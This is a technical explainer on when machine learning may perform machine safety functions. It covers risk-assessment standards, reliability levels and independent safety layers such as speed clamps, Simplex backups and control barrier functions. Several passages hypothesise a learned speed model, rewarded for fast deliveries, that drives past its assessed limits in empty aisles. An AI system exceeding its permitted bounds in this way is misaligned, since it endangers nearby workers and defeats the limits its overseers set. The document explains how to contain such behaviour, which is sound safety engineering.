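# When AI may perform a machine's safety functions: staying within assessed limits, meeting reliability targets and remaining assessable

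## Background: risk assessment, safety functions and reliability levels

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with control systems that protect people from machines. For example, a press stops when a hand interrupts a light beam, and a saw blade loses power when somebody opens its cover. These are safety functions, which carry out protective measures and whose failure could increase the risk to people. Most rely on switches, relays, light beams and short programs that an engineer can read line by line. Machine learning is attractive for protective work because it can do some things these devices cannot, such as telling a person from a pallet in a camera image. In 2021 four German occupational-safety specialists proposed three conditions for allowing it, using concepts from the existing system: the limits set in a risk assessment, the reliability that the assessment requires,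 and the methods for judging that reliability.

Four international standards form the core of that system. ISO 12100 covers risk assessment for all machines. ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 cover the control systems that carry out safety functions, and a manufacturer may choose either. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in all industries, and IEC 62061 adapts it for machinery.

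A hypothetical driverless transport vehicle can illustrate the whole procedure. It carries pallets through a factory hall without barriers, where people also walk. Cameras cover the path ahead, a trained model classifies what they record, and the brakes stop the vehicle if a person is in the way. The figures in this example are assumptions. The vehicle's person detection must reach a grade called Performance Level d, which allows on average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Ten times an hour, someone gets into the vehicle's path in such a way that only a stop prevents harm.

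### Assessing the machine

Under ISO 12100, the manufacturer first sets the limits of the machine. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, sorts them into limits of use (who operates the machine, with what training, and which bystanders may come near), limits of location (how far the machine moves and where people must stand), limits of time (service life and maintenance intervals) and other conditions such as temperature and dust. For the vehicle, the manufacturer might specify a top speed of one metre per second, a maximum load, a level indoor floor, electric lighting and ten stops an hour for pedestrians. The assessed limits are the bounds on speed, space, force, task and demand rate that the rest of the assessment relies on. They must allow for foreseeable misuse. For example, staff who have learned that the vehicle always stops may start to cut in front of it, which increases the number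 of stops.

The manufacturer next identifies hazards in every phase of the machine's life, from installation to cleaning, fault-finding and scrapping. The vehicle can hit someone, roll over a foot, pin a person against a rack or drop its load. For each hazardous situation, the manufacturer estimates the risk from the severity of the harm and the probability that it occurs. That probability depends on how often and how long people are in the danger zone, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether a person could still get out of the way. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, acknowledges that many applications allow only a qualitative estimate, and cautions against presuming a low risk from a small number of accidents.

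The manufacturer then evaluates the risk by deciding whether it needs further reduction. If it does, the measures follow a fixed order. Design changes come first, such as a lower top speed, a lighter vehicle or the removal of edges that can shear a hand. Guards and protective devices come second, and warnings, instructions and training come last. This order reflects experience, because a machine designed to be slow stays slow even when people defeat a safeguard or ignore a sign. The manufacturer repeats the assessment after each measure, since a new safeguard may introduce a hazard of its own. In the hall, design changes cannot remove all the risk. A vehicle carrying a pallet of goods at walking pace can still break a leg, and a fence would defeat the purpose of the hall, so the vehicle must detect people and stop.

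How much risk may remain is disputed. ISO 12100 dates from 2010, and its revision has stalled more than once. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 'Safety of Machinery' Reaches Critical Stage* describes a negative vote on the second draft and a continuing disagreement over the term "tolerable risk". The term is common internationally, but the EU's Machinery Regulation uses "residual risk" instead. The French labour ministry objected that a flowchart in the draft would let designers stop reducing risk early, once they reached a "tolerable" level. According to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, the third draft, of August 2026, kept the flowchart unchanged.

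The drafts also make two brief additions about AI to the procedure. They include limits on the use of AI, such as the type of data used for training, among the limits of use, and they list "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI among the reasons why a machine may malfunction. For detail, they refer to other documents, including ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report on machine learning designed to act within specific limits.

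### From a remaining risk to a required level

After deciding that a control system must deal with a risk, the manufacturer has to specify the safety function. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, lists what the specification should contain, including the triggering event, the reaction that leads to a safe state, the time allowed for that reaction, the operating modes in which the function must be active, the behaviour on loss of power, and the demand rate. A demand is an event in which the safety function must act to prevent harm, and the demand rate is how often this happens. For the vehicle, the trigger is a person inside the stopping distance, the reaction is braking to a standstill, and the demand rate is ten an hour.

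The specification also states how dependable the function must be. ISO 13849-1 has a scale of five Performance Levels (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). The manufacturer determines the required level by judging whether the worst realistic injury is slight or serious, whether people are in the danger zone seldom or often, and whether they can avoid the harm. In the hall, the injury could be permanent and people are around all day, but the vehicle moves at walking pace, so someone who sees it coming can usually step aside. These answers lead to PL d. If people could hardly avoid the harm, the result would be PL e.

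The required reliability level depends partly on whether people can avoid the hazard. Under the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, any one of three circumstances can be enough to treat avoidance as scarcely possible: the hazard develops fast, people lack room to escape, or people cannot perceive the hazard. A quieter motor or a narrower aisle could therefore raise the level that the vehicle's person detection has to reach, even if the detection itself does not change. A manufacturer who alters the assessed limits has to derive the required level again.

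IEC 62061 has its own scale, the Safety Integrity Level (SIL), and assigns a level by scoring the risk. Lundteigen works through the example of a circular saw whose blade must stop when the operator opens the door. Severity scores 4, the maximum, because the saw could kill the operator or sever an arm. Exposure scores 4, the probability of the event 3 and the difficulty of avoiding harm 3. These last three scores add up to 10, which the standard's matrix combines with the severity of 4 to give SIL 2. The questions in ISO 13849-1 give PL d for the same saw, which is equivalent to SIL 2.

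Both scales are based on PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act when it is needed. For functions that seldom have to act, engineers use PFD, the average probability that the function fails on demand. The table combines the PFH bands in Lundteigen with the PFD bands in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) and adds the PFH band that IEC 61508 assigns to SIL 4. Each band includes its lower bound and excludes its upper one.

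| PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | PL | SIL | PFD (low demand only) | Risk reduction in low demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | – | – | – |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
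| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | – | 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

SIL 4 has no counterpart in machinery, and IEC 62061 does not permit it. Lundteigen suspects this is because machines need so much interaction with their operators that human error would make such a low failure rate very hard to sustain.

A single vehicle at the upper edge of PL d would have one dangerous failure in about 114 years of uninterrupted running, but a fleet of a thousand would have almost nine a year. The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake, so engineers add up the PFH values of its parts, and the total for the cameras, computer, model and brakes must stay below 10⁻⁶ per hour.

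The choice between PFH and PFD depends on how often demands arrive. In low-demand operation, they arrive no more than once a year, as with a valve that shuts off a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. If the pressure gets too high once in ten years and the operator will accept one accident in 5,000 years, the valve may fail on one demand in 500. That is a PFD of 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 band. Regular testing helps a great deal here, because a technician can find a stuck valve before the next demand.

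ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 cover only high-demand operation, in which demands come more than once a year. The vehicle faces ten demands an hour, each when a person steps into its path. If its detection breaks down, the next person steps into its path about six minutes later on average, long before any inspection. Almost every undetected breakdown therefore leads to a dangerous encounter, so the frequency of these breakdowns roughly equals the frequency of dangerous encounters, whether the vehicle meets ten people an hour or fifty. This reasoning depends on the function working until it breaks and then staying broken.

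### Random and systematic faults

Engineers can calculate a PFH because hardware wears out at rates they can measure. Lundteigen's saw has a door switch and a contactor, the heavy relay that cuts power to the motor. In the example, 10 per cent of such contactors have failed dangerously after two million operations. If the operator opens the door once a minute during a 16-hour shift, every day of the year, the contactor operates 350,400 times a year. Its dangerous failure rate is then about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is too high for PL d. But a built-in check detects 75 per cent of these failures in time and stops the saw. This share, called the diagnostic coverage, leaves 5 × 10⁻⁷ undetected failures per hour. The switch lasts ten times as long, has a diagnostic coverage of 60 per cent and adds 0.8 × 10⁻⁷. The total, 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, is within the band for PL d. A PFH within the band is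 not sufficient, because ISO 13849-1 also requires the designer to use one of five basic architectures, and the two most demanding must tolerate any single fault.

Worn contacts are random faults, which come from chance hardware breakdowns. Nobody can predict when one will happen, but the average rate is stable enough to plan with. Systematic faults are part of the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025), in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, the German accident insurers' handbook on ISO 13849, trace them to causes that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures can remove. Examples are a wrong specification and a sensor in an environment it was never meant for. A spare copy of the same part does little against systematic faults, because both copies have the same fault. Hauke and colleagues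 see more benefit in diversity, meaning channels that do the same job by different means.

All software faults are systematic. Code does not wear out, and a line that mishandles a certain input does so every time that input arrives. How often the fault causes trouble therefore depends on how often the input occurs, which varies with the place of use. Engineers call the frequency of each kind of input in actual use the operational profile. A manufacturer who sold one controller to a bakery and a cold store might need two failure rates for the same program, and would have to know both operational profiles in advance. Past failures are also a poor guide, because developers repair the faults they find and the record then describes an earlier version of the program.

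For these reasons the conventional standards regulate how developers write software instead of assigning it a failure rate, and the PFH calculation has no term for software. Under ISO 13849-1, developers start from a written specification, design the system and its modules, and write the code. They then test each module, the assembled software and the complete safety function. Every stage includes a review. The standard requires stricter measures for a higher required PL. After a change, developers have to work out what it affects and validate those parts again. The procedure relies on a specification precise enough to check the code against. DGUV points out that the software section of the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

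### Trained models, frozen and learning

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. To build one that detects people, developers choose a general mathematical form, usually a neural network with many adjustable values called parameters, and collect pictures in which every person has been marked by hand. An algorithm changes the parameters in small steps until the model's outputs agree with the marks on nearly all the pictures. The developers then test the model on pictures not used in training. Nobody writes down what a person looks like, so a reviewer has no line of code to compare with a specification. The model can also give a wrong output when the hardware has no defect. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a camera-based detector that, when the lights are out, reports with high confidence that nobody is there.

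A frozen model's parameters no longer change in operation. The vehicle in the hall therefore runs the version that the manufacturer tested, and the test results still apply for as long as the hall resembles the test conditions. With continuing learning, data gathered during use keep changing the parameters. A vehicle that learned this way might get better at recognising the orange vests of the day shift and worse at recognising a visitor in a dark coat, and within a week it would be running a version that nobody had assessed. As Hauke and colleagues reproduce it, the classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, allows AI to learn during operation only where it has no effect on a safety function. AI that forms part of a safety function, or can influence one indirectly, must finish learning during development. The illustrative vehicle follows that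 rule, and its model is frozen at release.

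## The three conditions and the cases they separate

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law on artificial intelligence and another to replace the Machinery Directive, the EU's safety law for machines. Later that year, in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021) asked when AI may perform a machine's safety functions and whether the proposals answered that question. Corrado Mattiuzzo wrote for KAN, the commission through which German employers, employees, governments and accident insurers influence technical standards. Silvia Vock, Thomas Mössner and Stefan Voß worked at BAuA, the federal institute for occupational safety and health.

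Manufacturers have to assess a machine's risks before they sell it, and the four specialists doubted that anyone could do this for complex machine learning. The designers of a neural network often cannot explain its behaviour even after the event. Its training data are also only a sample of the inputs it may meet, so an untried input could always lead to a wrong decision. The article therefore sets three conditions for safety-related control functions:

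1. The function must not cause the machine to exceed the limits defined in the risk assessment.
2. The function must perform with the reliability that the risk assessment specifies for it.
3. Methods must exist for judging that reliability as part of the risk assessment.

The first two conditions, staying within assessed limits and meeting reliability targets, concern the machine itself. The third, remaining assessable, depends on what engineers know how to check, so a function that fails it today could pass in ten years without any change to its software.

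### Four cases

Mattiuzzo and colleagues sort control systems by whether their decisions can affect safety, whether proven methods can assess those decisions, and whether the rest of the machine would limit the effects of a wrong one. The table shows their conclusions under the Machinery Directive, which the new regulation replaces in January 2027.

| Case | Can the decisions affect safety? | Can proven methods assess them? | Does the machine's design contain wrong decisions? | Compatible with the directive? |
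|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Not needed | Not needed | No safety question arises |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| 2a | Yes | Not yet | Yes, with the required reliability | Yes, under conditions |
| 2b | Yes | Not yet | No | No |

A packaging robot illustrates case 0. Machine learning improves the way it stacks parts of varying size on a pallet, while the machine's design enforces limits on the pallet's dimensions and weight. ISO used the same example in its 2021 technical report on machine learning and saw no effect on safety. Mattiuzzo and colleagues add that the risk assessment must state how often the safety functions that enforce the limits will have to act, and that the learned strategy must not make them act more often than that.

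Suppose a robot's weight limiter breaks down once in 500 years on average, and technicians test it once a year. A breakdown then goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the limiter is out of action 0.1 per cent of the time. If the robot attempts an overweight load once in ten years, one gets through about every 10,000 years. If the robot learns a strategy that attempts one every day, almost every breakdown lets an overload through. That happens about once in 500 years, which makes the risk twenty times higher with the same limiter. People can also place demands on safety equipment. In another of the examples, a laser cutter learns how to lift finished parts out of a metal sheet with 2,500 suction cups. Guards keep staff away from the cutting table, but staff have to get past them to clear a jam, so a strategy that causes more jams puts more demands on the guards.

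Case 1 allows AI in a safety function without special restrictions. For example, sensors in an aluminium die-casting plant measure pressure and temperature, and the plant shuts down if either leaves its safe range. Another program, which can also trigger a stop, checks for faults in the sensors, the network and the hardware using a decision tree, a model that sorts its inputs through a branching series of questions. An algorithm derives the questions from data, but engineers can read them, and the tree does not change in operation. Developers can therefore check it with recognised methods for ordinary software. The plant can also use fewer duplicate components, because the tree detects faults that the duplicates would otherwise have to cover. Mattiuzzo and colleagues caution that a decision tree can be too complex for the proven methods, so the type of model alone does not determine whether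 a system falls under Case 1.

Two driverless vehicles illustrate the difference between cases 2a and 2b. Both carry loads through a clearly marked area that people can enter, learn better routes as they work, and have protective sensors. The case 2a vehicle adjusts its speed to avoid collisions using rules that engineers have programmed. The case 2b vehicle does this using a machine-learning model that nobody can interpret and that continues to learn in operation.

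A badly chosen route can take the first vehicle into a busy part of the hall, so its collision avoidance has to meet much higher requirements than it would on a vehicle with its own lane. The sensors and programmed rules still slow the vehicle down, however. In the second vehicle, the learned model chooses the speed, which makes it part of the protection. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A vehicle that slows by one metre per second every second needs half a metre to stop from one metre per second, but two metres from two. If the model picks the higher speed at the wrong moment, the sensors may detect a person too late for the vehicle to stop. Mattiuzzo and colleagues concede that the second vehicle does not necessarily create new hazards, but they reject it because nobody can assess its risks with proven methods.

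The second vehicle's speed model is both opaque and still learning, so the example leaves it unclear whether either property alone would rule the vehicle out. According to the article, models that no longer learn can also be hard to assess. The illustrative vehicle in the factory hall has a frozen model, but that model alone determines whether anyone is in the way. Without a proven method for assessing the model or an independent safeguard behind it, this vehicle also falls into case 2b.

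Both of the article's vehicles are variations on one in ISO's report. In ISO's example, AI chooses the route and speed within a fixed boundary and speed range, and sensors detect bystanders and slow or stop the vehicle. ISO compares this vehicle with one on predetermined routes and finds some less obvious differences, such as brake wear becoming only partly predictable when the vehicle varies its own speed. ISO concludes that the ISO 12100 procedure can deal completely with the risks of AI, as long as the manufacturer specifies limits and addresses the risks within them.

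This conclusion applies only within the report's scope, which excludes AI designed to act beyond specified limits and AI in safety-related sensors or other safety-related parts of control systems. A manufacturer can therefore use the report for the packaging robot or for learned route planning, but not for a camera model that has to detect people. ISO still lists the 2021 edition as the published one.

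Mattiuzzo and colleagues name four criteria that would make the second vehicle acceptable. First, developers need a recognised method for producing the learned speed adjustment, for instance in a harmonised standard, a European standard that manufacturers can follow to show that they comply with the law. Second, they need a way to check the algorithm's reliability, which could also come from such a standard. Third, the complete safety function, including the AI, must reach its required PL or SIL. Fourth, a check after each optimisation step must ensure that the vehicle stays within the assessed limits.

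The fourth criterion allows continuing learning, which the classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469 later ruled out for safety functions. The criterion would be hard to meet in practice. For example, a vehicle that changes its model every night would need a nightly check thorough enough to replace the manufacturer's own validation.

### How a system can fail just one condition

A system can meet any two of the three conditions and fail the third, as variants of the hall vehicle show. The vehicle's assessed top speed is one metre per second, its person detection must reach PL d, and it faces ten demands an hour.

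In one variant, a learned function slows the vehicle whenever the sensors detect a person, and accepted tests show that it fails less than once in a million hours. But the function has also learned to drive at two metres per second in empty aisles. Someone who steps out from behind a rack may be closer than the braking distance, even though the function works as it did in the tests. This variant fails the first condition. The breach also undermines the reliability target, because PL d was chosen on the assumption that the vehicle moves at walking pace, when people can usually step aside.

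Another variant never exceeds its limits, and testers have an accepted way to measure how often its detection misses a person. They find one miss in 10,000 demands. At ten demands an hour, that is one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours, a thousand times the rate PL d allows. The vehicle therefore fails the second condition.

The last variant stays within its limits and would fail only once in ten million hours, but nobody has a method for establishing this. Ten such vehicles could run for a year, about 88,000 hours in total, without a dangerous failure, but a design with ten times as many failures as PL d allows would have a 42 per cent chance of the same record. The vehicle is safe enough, but it fails the third condition because an inspector cannot tell it from an unsafe one. The third condition therefore keeps some good systems off the market in order to exclude bad ones that look the same.

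### The ten principles of the accident insurers' test bodies

In April 2021, DGUV Test, the test and certification bodies of the German accident insurers, published *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Several of its ten principles cover matters that the three conditions leave out. Manufacturers must monitor the quality of the data, store the data behind each decision with a timestamp, protect the system against manipulation and observe how it behaves in the field. They must observe it in the field because the first condition is difficult to apply when people look so different, and workplaces change so much, that a manufacturer cannot fully specify in advance what a person detector will encounter.

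Other principles concern the control system. A "decision-maker", usually a controller, must keep the AI-controlled machine at an acceptable level of risk, for instance by switching it to a restricted mode or shutting it down. The decision-maker must meet a functional safety standard at the level the risk assessment requires. Continued learning must have no dangerous effect on safety functions. A manufacturer who follows these rules will usually end up with case 2a, in which AI operates the machine and a conventional controller enforces the limits. DGUV Test also allows AI in the decision-maker if the data, hardware and software meet certain requirements, but gives no test method or threshold for them.

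The principles are stricter than the article on one point, because DGUV Test says manufacturers should prefer conventional technology to AI if it can do the task. DGUV Test bases this preference on the state of the art in 2021. Safety functions for serious hazards often have two channels, so that one still works if the other develops a fault, and the functional safety standards then contained no specific requirements for AI. DGUV Test expects to adapt or even abandon the preference as technology advances. Mattiuzzo and colleagues state no such preference. They accept the decision tree in the die-casting plant because engineers can assess it, even though it replaces duplicate components. On a literal reading of DGUV Test's first principle, the plant should keep the duplicates.

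Under the second principle, an AI-based assistance system supports people but does not count as a safety function. IFA (2024), the accident insurers' research and testing institute, describes a circular saw with a camera system that detects hands near the blade and lowers the blade beneath the table within a fraction of a second. IFA tested the system with different skin colours, tattoos, dirt, lighting and hand positions. It passed, but IFA classed it as an assistance system, so the saw must keep its conventional blade guard.

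An assistance system can intervene as forcefully as a safety function, but the risk assessment does not rely on it. *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz* (Beckers, 2025) explains the German test bodies' rules for such systems, GS-BAU-70. Formally, an assistance system contributes nothing to the required risk reduction, so a manufacturer may add it only to safeguards that are already sufficient. It must not create new hazards. The rules are not specific to AI. In 2025, testers applied them to a road roller that detects people with laser sensors and can brake to a standstill, according to IFA's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*.

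This arrangement lets workers benefit from AI before anyone can prove its reliability, and it provides experience from real workplaces. It also means that AI cannot replace an existing safeguard, even one that works badly. IFA reports that operators often adjust the saw's blade guard incorrectly, which leads to serious hand injuries, yet the saw must still rely on the guard to meet its safety requirements.

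Assistance may also change how people behave. An operator who has watched the saw blade drop away from a hand may start to work closer to the blade. Mattiuzzo and colleagues place a similar system, an acoustic warning on a machine tool that already has adequate guards, in case 2a, but they explicitly do not consider its effect on operators. DGUV Test addresses this problem in its eighth principle, which forbids AI from making a machine seem safer than it is.

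### Proof or strong evidence

To count as a protective device, the saw's camera system would have to be shown to recognise all hands in every work situation. IFA considers such proof impossible for machine learning, which is the reason for its decision on the saw. A light curtain comes much closer to meeting this demand because any opaque object above a certain size interrupts a beam, whatever it looks like.

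IFA's test is stricter than the second condition, since even PL e tolerates some dangerous failures. One reason to be stricter with a trained model is that a detector unable to recognise a particular glove puts the same worker at risk every day, whereas chance breakdowns are spread across all users. Testing cannot easily find all such gaps. Beckers points out that AI systems are deterministic at their core, but that tiny changes in conditions can sometimes greatly alter their decisions.

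Developers can instead collect strong indirect evidence. For the hall vehicle, they might show that their pictures cover all the clothing and lighting in the hall, that independent reviewers checked the labels, and that monitoring would reveal a drop in performance. Together, this evidence may justify confidence, though it doesn't prove that the vehicle will detect the next person. Mattiuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that the nuclear and aerospace industries have long used arguments of this kind. They object that safety then depends mainly on criteria for the process, when it should depend on verifiable properties of the product. They argue that one must show that such criteria are complete and reliable before relying on them. In early 2021, Mattiuzzo had already argued in KAN's *Is product safety compatible with complex, artificial intelligence?* that, strictly speaking, legislators could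 not even set framework rules until somebody had proved the underlying assumptions.

The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because assessors applying ISO 13849-1 also judge conventional safety software by how developers produce it. According to the article, they use inductive arguments to decide whether software is suitable for safety-related use. Conventional software still has an advantage, because reviewers can check it against a written specification. The case for demanding more from a trained model rests on this advantage and weakens as methods for examining models improve.

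BAuA's researchers have since moved towards indirect evidence. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) see a consensus among safety researchers that safety cases, also called assurance cases, are the state-of-the-art approach for AI. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Vock also co-wrote the 2021 article. The researchers are still concerned about completeness, but they now give it as a reason to use safety cases. Neither of the new EU laws explains why meeting its requirements makes a machine safe, so a safety case would have to.

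In the same paper, Wolny and colleagues acknowledge that there is only weak empirical evidence that safety cases work, that researchers disagree about how to structure them, and that nobody has published a detailed one for AI in machinery. They propose to develop a public example that others can criticise. They also suggest introducing machines in stages, with fewer human supervisors as field data confirm the assumptions. This research proposal does not commit BAuA to accepting any particular machine.

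KAN's view has changed less. Its *Standardization of AI* (2025), a position paper agreed between employers, employees, governments and accident insurers, calls for adapting the established functional safety methods to AI. It acknowledges that these methods cannot yet evaluate every AI process and asks for case-by-case decisions. For safety functions and safety-related assistance, however, it says manufacturers must demonstrate that wrong decisions by the AI cannot lead to unsafe behaviour of the whole system. Read literally, this requires the containment of case 2a even when the AI has been shown to be reliable. It would exclude a vehicle that met all four criteria of 2021 but had no safeguard apart from its model.

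The accident insurers have kept the same practice but changed their reasons for it. In 2024 IFA attributed the missing proof to machine learning itself. A year later, Beckers attributed the difficulty to missing standards as well as complex testing, and expected a proof to become more likely as research and regulation advance. Svenja Granderath of the wood and metal industries' insurer, writing in DGUV Forum (2026), concludes that AI can currently support safety functions but not replace them, because the standards and regulations are incomplete. In her view, PL and SIL apply only to a limited extent to AI that changes dynamically. She expects that the principles of 2021 could become the basis for future tests of AI in machines.

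## Keeping AI within the assessed limits with an independent safety layer

In case 2a, AI may influence safety even though no one can yet assess it, provided the machine's design limits the effects of its wrong decisions. Engineers usually do this with a separate safety layer. The AI proposes an action, such as a speed or a steering angle, and a simpler system checks it before it reaches the motors. If the action would take the machine past an assessed limit, the layer blocks or replaces it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as constraining the learned controller's authority, rather than trying to make the controller fully verifiable.

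With such a layer, the AI needs no Performance Level of its own. The layer enforces the limits, so it has to reach the required level and be simple enough to assess with the established methods. On the hall vehicle, it might consist of wheel-speed sensors, a laser scanner, a safety controller and the brakes, all with known failure rates. It also has to be independent of the AI. If the layer took its speed reading from the AI's computer, one fault in that computer could disable both the AI and the layer.

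The first condition of 2021 calls for this kind of containment, and the EU's Machinery Regulation has a related rule on a machine's task and movement space. The three common designs are a fixed limiter, a switch to a backup controller, and a filter that changes the AI's command only as much as necessary.

### A fixed limit on speed

A fixed limiter passes any command within the permitted range and replaces any other with the nearest permitted value. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls this clamping. With a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second, for example, the limiter reduces a request for 2.0 to 1.5. An engineer can check this rule without knowing anything about the AI.

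Choosing the limit takes more work, because the permissible speed depends on how far ahead the sensors detect people. Suppose the manufacturer reassesses the hall vehicle for 1.5 metres per second, so that it can move more pallets. A laser scanner watches a protective field that extends five metres ahead, and the vehicle brakes as soon as anything enters it. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, give a formula for the smallest adequate field R:

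R = v·t + w·(t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

Here v is the machine's speed, t the reaction time of the scanner, controller and brakes, a the braking deceleration and w the person's walking speed, which the standard ISO 13855 sets at 1.6 metres per second. The first term is the distance the machine covers before the brakes engage, the second is the distance the person walks towards the machine before it stops, and the third is the machine's braking distance. C allows for measurement error and for the part of the body that can reach into the field before the scanner detects it.

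Bajrami and colleagues use the formula for robot arms, but it describes any machine and person moving towards each other. In 2025, ISO gave the separation-distance formulas for robots more weight by moving them from a technical specification into a normative annex of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots (*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026).

The table applies the formula to the hall vehicle, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, braking at one metre per second squared and C set to zero.

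| Speed (m/s) | Vehicle before braking (m) | Vehicle while braking (m) | Person walking (m) | Field needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.08 | 2.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.13 | 2.88 | 4.46 |
| 2.0 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 3.68 | 6.28 |

The five-metre field is long enough at 1.5 metres per second and leaves about half a metre for C. At 2.0 metres per second, it is more than a metre too short. If the scanner detects someone five metres away when the vehicle is travelling at that speed, the vehicle and the person collide about 1.6 seconds later, with the vehicle still moving at 0.66 metres per second.

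A speed model rewarded in training for fast deliveries can easily create this situation, as with the variant of the hall vehicle that learned to drive at two metres per second in empty aisles. Testing the scanner would not reveal the error, so something outside the model has to cap the speed. For a five-metre field, the formula gives a maximum of about 1.65 metres per second, or less once C is included.

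Some layers vary the speed cap with distance. In the robot cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, the robot stops when a person enters the protective field. In the surrounding warning field, the permitted speed rises linearly from zero at the inner edge to full speed at the outer edge. Bajrami and colleagues found this linear rule sufficient and easy for a safety assessor to understand, though more elaborate rules are possible.

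### Switching to a backup controller

A fixed limiter can't prevent every dangerous situation, because an acceptable speed in one place is too fast in another. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the safety rules now from the smaller "safe set" of states from which the machine can keep satisfying them with the brakes it has. For example, a hall vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres per second one metre from a rack is within its speed cap but outside the safe set, because it needs 1.58 metres to stop.

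The Simplex architecture keeps a machine inside the safe set by holding a backup controller ready. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller that need not be trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the machine. Engineers first used the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. On the hall vehicle, the backup could be a short program that brakes in a straight line. The monitor would compare the stopping distance with the free space ahead many times a second and switch to the backup just before the space became too short.

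The standards organisation ASTM has developed this idea into a standard for aircraft, mainly drones. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) calls the method run-time assurance. It adds a component that checks sensor data before the monitor and the backup use them. The designer also has to set outer bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a threshold inside them at which the backup takes over.

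The space between the boundaries gives the backup time to act. Suppose the hall vehicle must never exceed 1.65 metres per second, relies on a monitor instead of a clamp, and can speed up by one metre per second every second. During the reaction time of 0.3 seconds it can gain 0.3 metres per second, so the monitor must step in at 1.35 metres per second. A slower monitor would need a lower threshold, which would further reduce the vehicle's usable speed.

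ASTM describes four possible outcomes. The AI may never reach the threshold. If it crosses the threshold, the backup may bring the aircraft back and return control to the AI, or it may keep the aircraft safe between the two boundaries without being able to return control. In the worst case, the aircraft leaves the outer bounds despite the backup, which ASTM counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system. To avoid this, designers must determine in advance the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and the backup can recover from it, and restrict the aircraft to those conditions. The hall vehicle needs the same restriction. On a floor slippery enough to halve its braking, it would need almost eight metres at 1.5 metres per second, so the five-metre field would be too short even though no component had failed.

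ASTM uses the F-16 fighter as an example of such a system. A pilot flies the aircraft in place of an AI, and an automatic system takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

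The layer's main advantage for AI is that engineers can verify it separately. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. A manufacturer could retrain a route planner every month while keeping the same layer. However, ASTM cautions designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor main controller. It also advises them to prevent chattering (frequent switching back and forth).

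A cautious backup can make the AI almost useless. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the AI can operate only in the region from which engineers have certified that the backup can recover. If they can certify recovery only from low speeds, the AI has to stay slow. The paper's method enlarges this region by calculating it for the current situation and choosing among several backups. In tests with mobile robots, the design remained safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and also when the main controller was a model trained to imitate another controller.

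### Changing the command as little as possible

A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive while the machine has room to spare, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative beyond it. For a machine in state x, the layer accepts a command u only if

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. Its first term is the change that happens regardless of the command, such as when a person walks closer, and its second is the change that the command controls. On the right, α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The simplest choice is a constant γ times h. The inequality lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. If h starts positive, it never goes negative, as long as some available command always satisfies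 the inequality. If the AI's command violates the inequality, the layer substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

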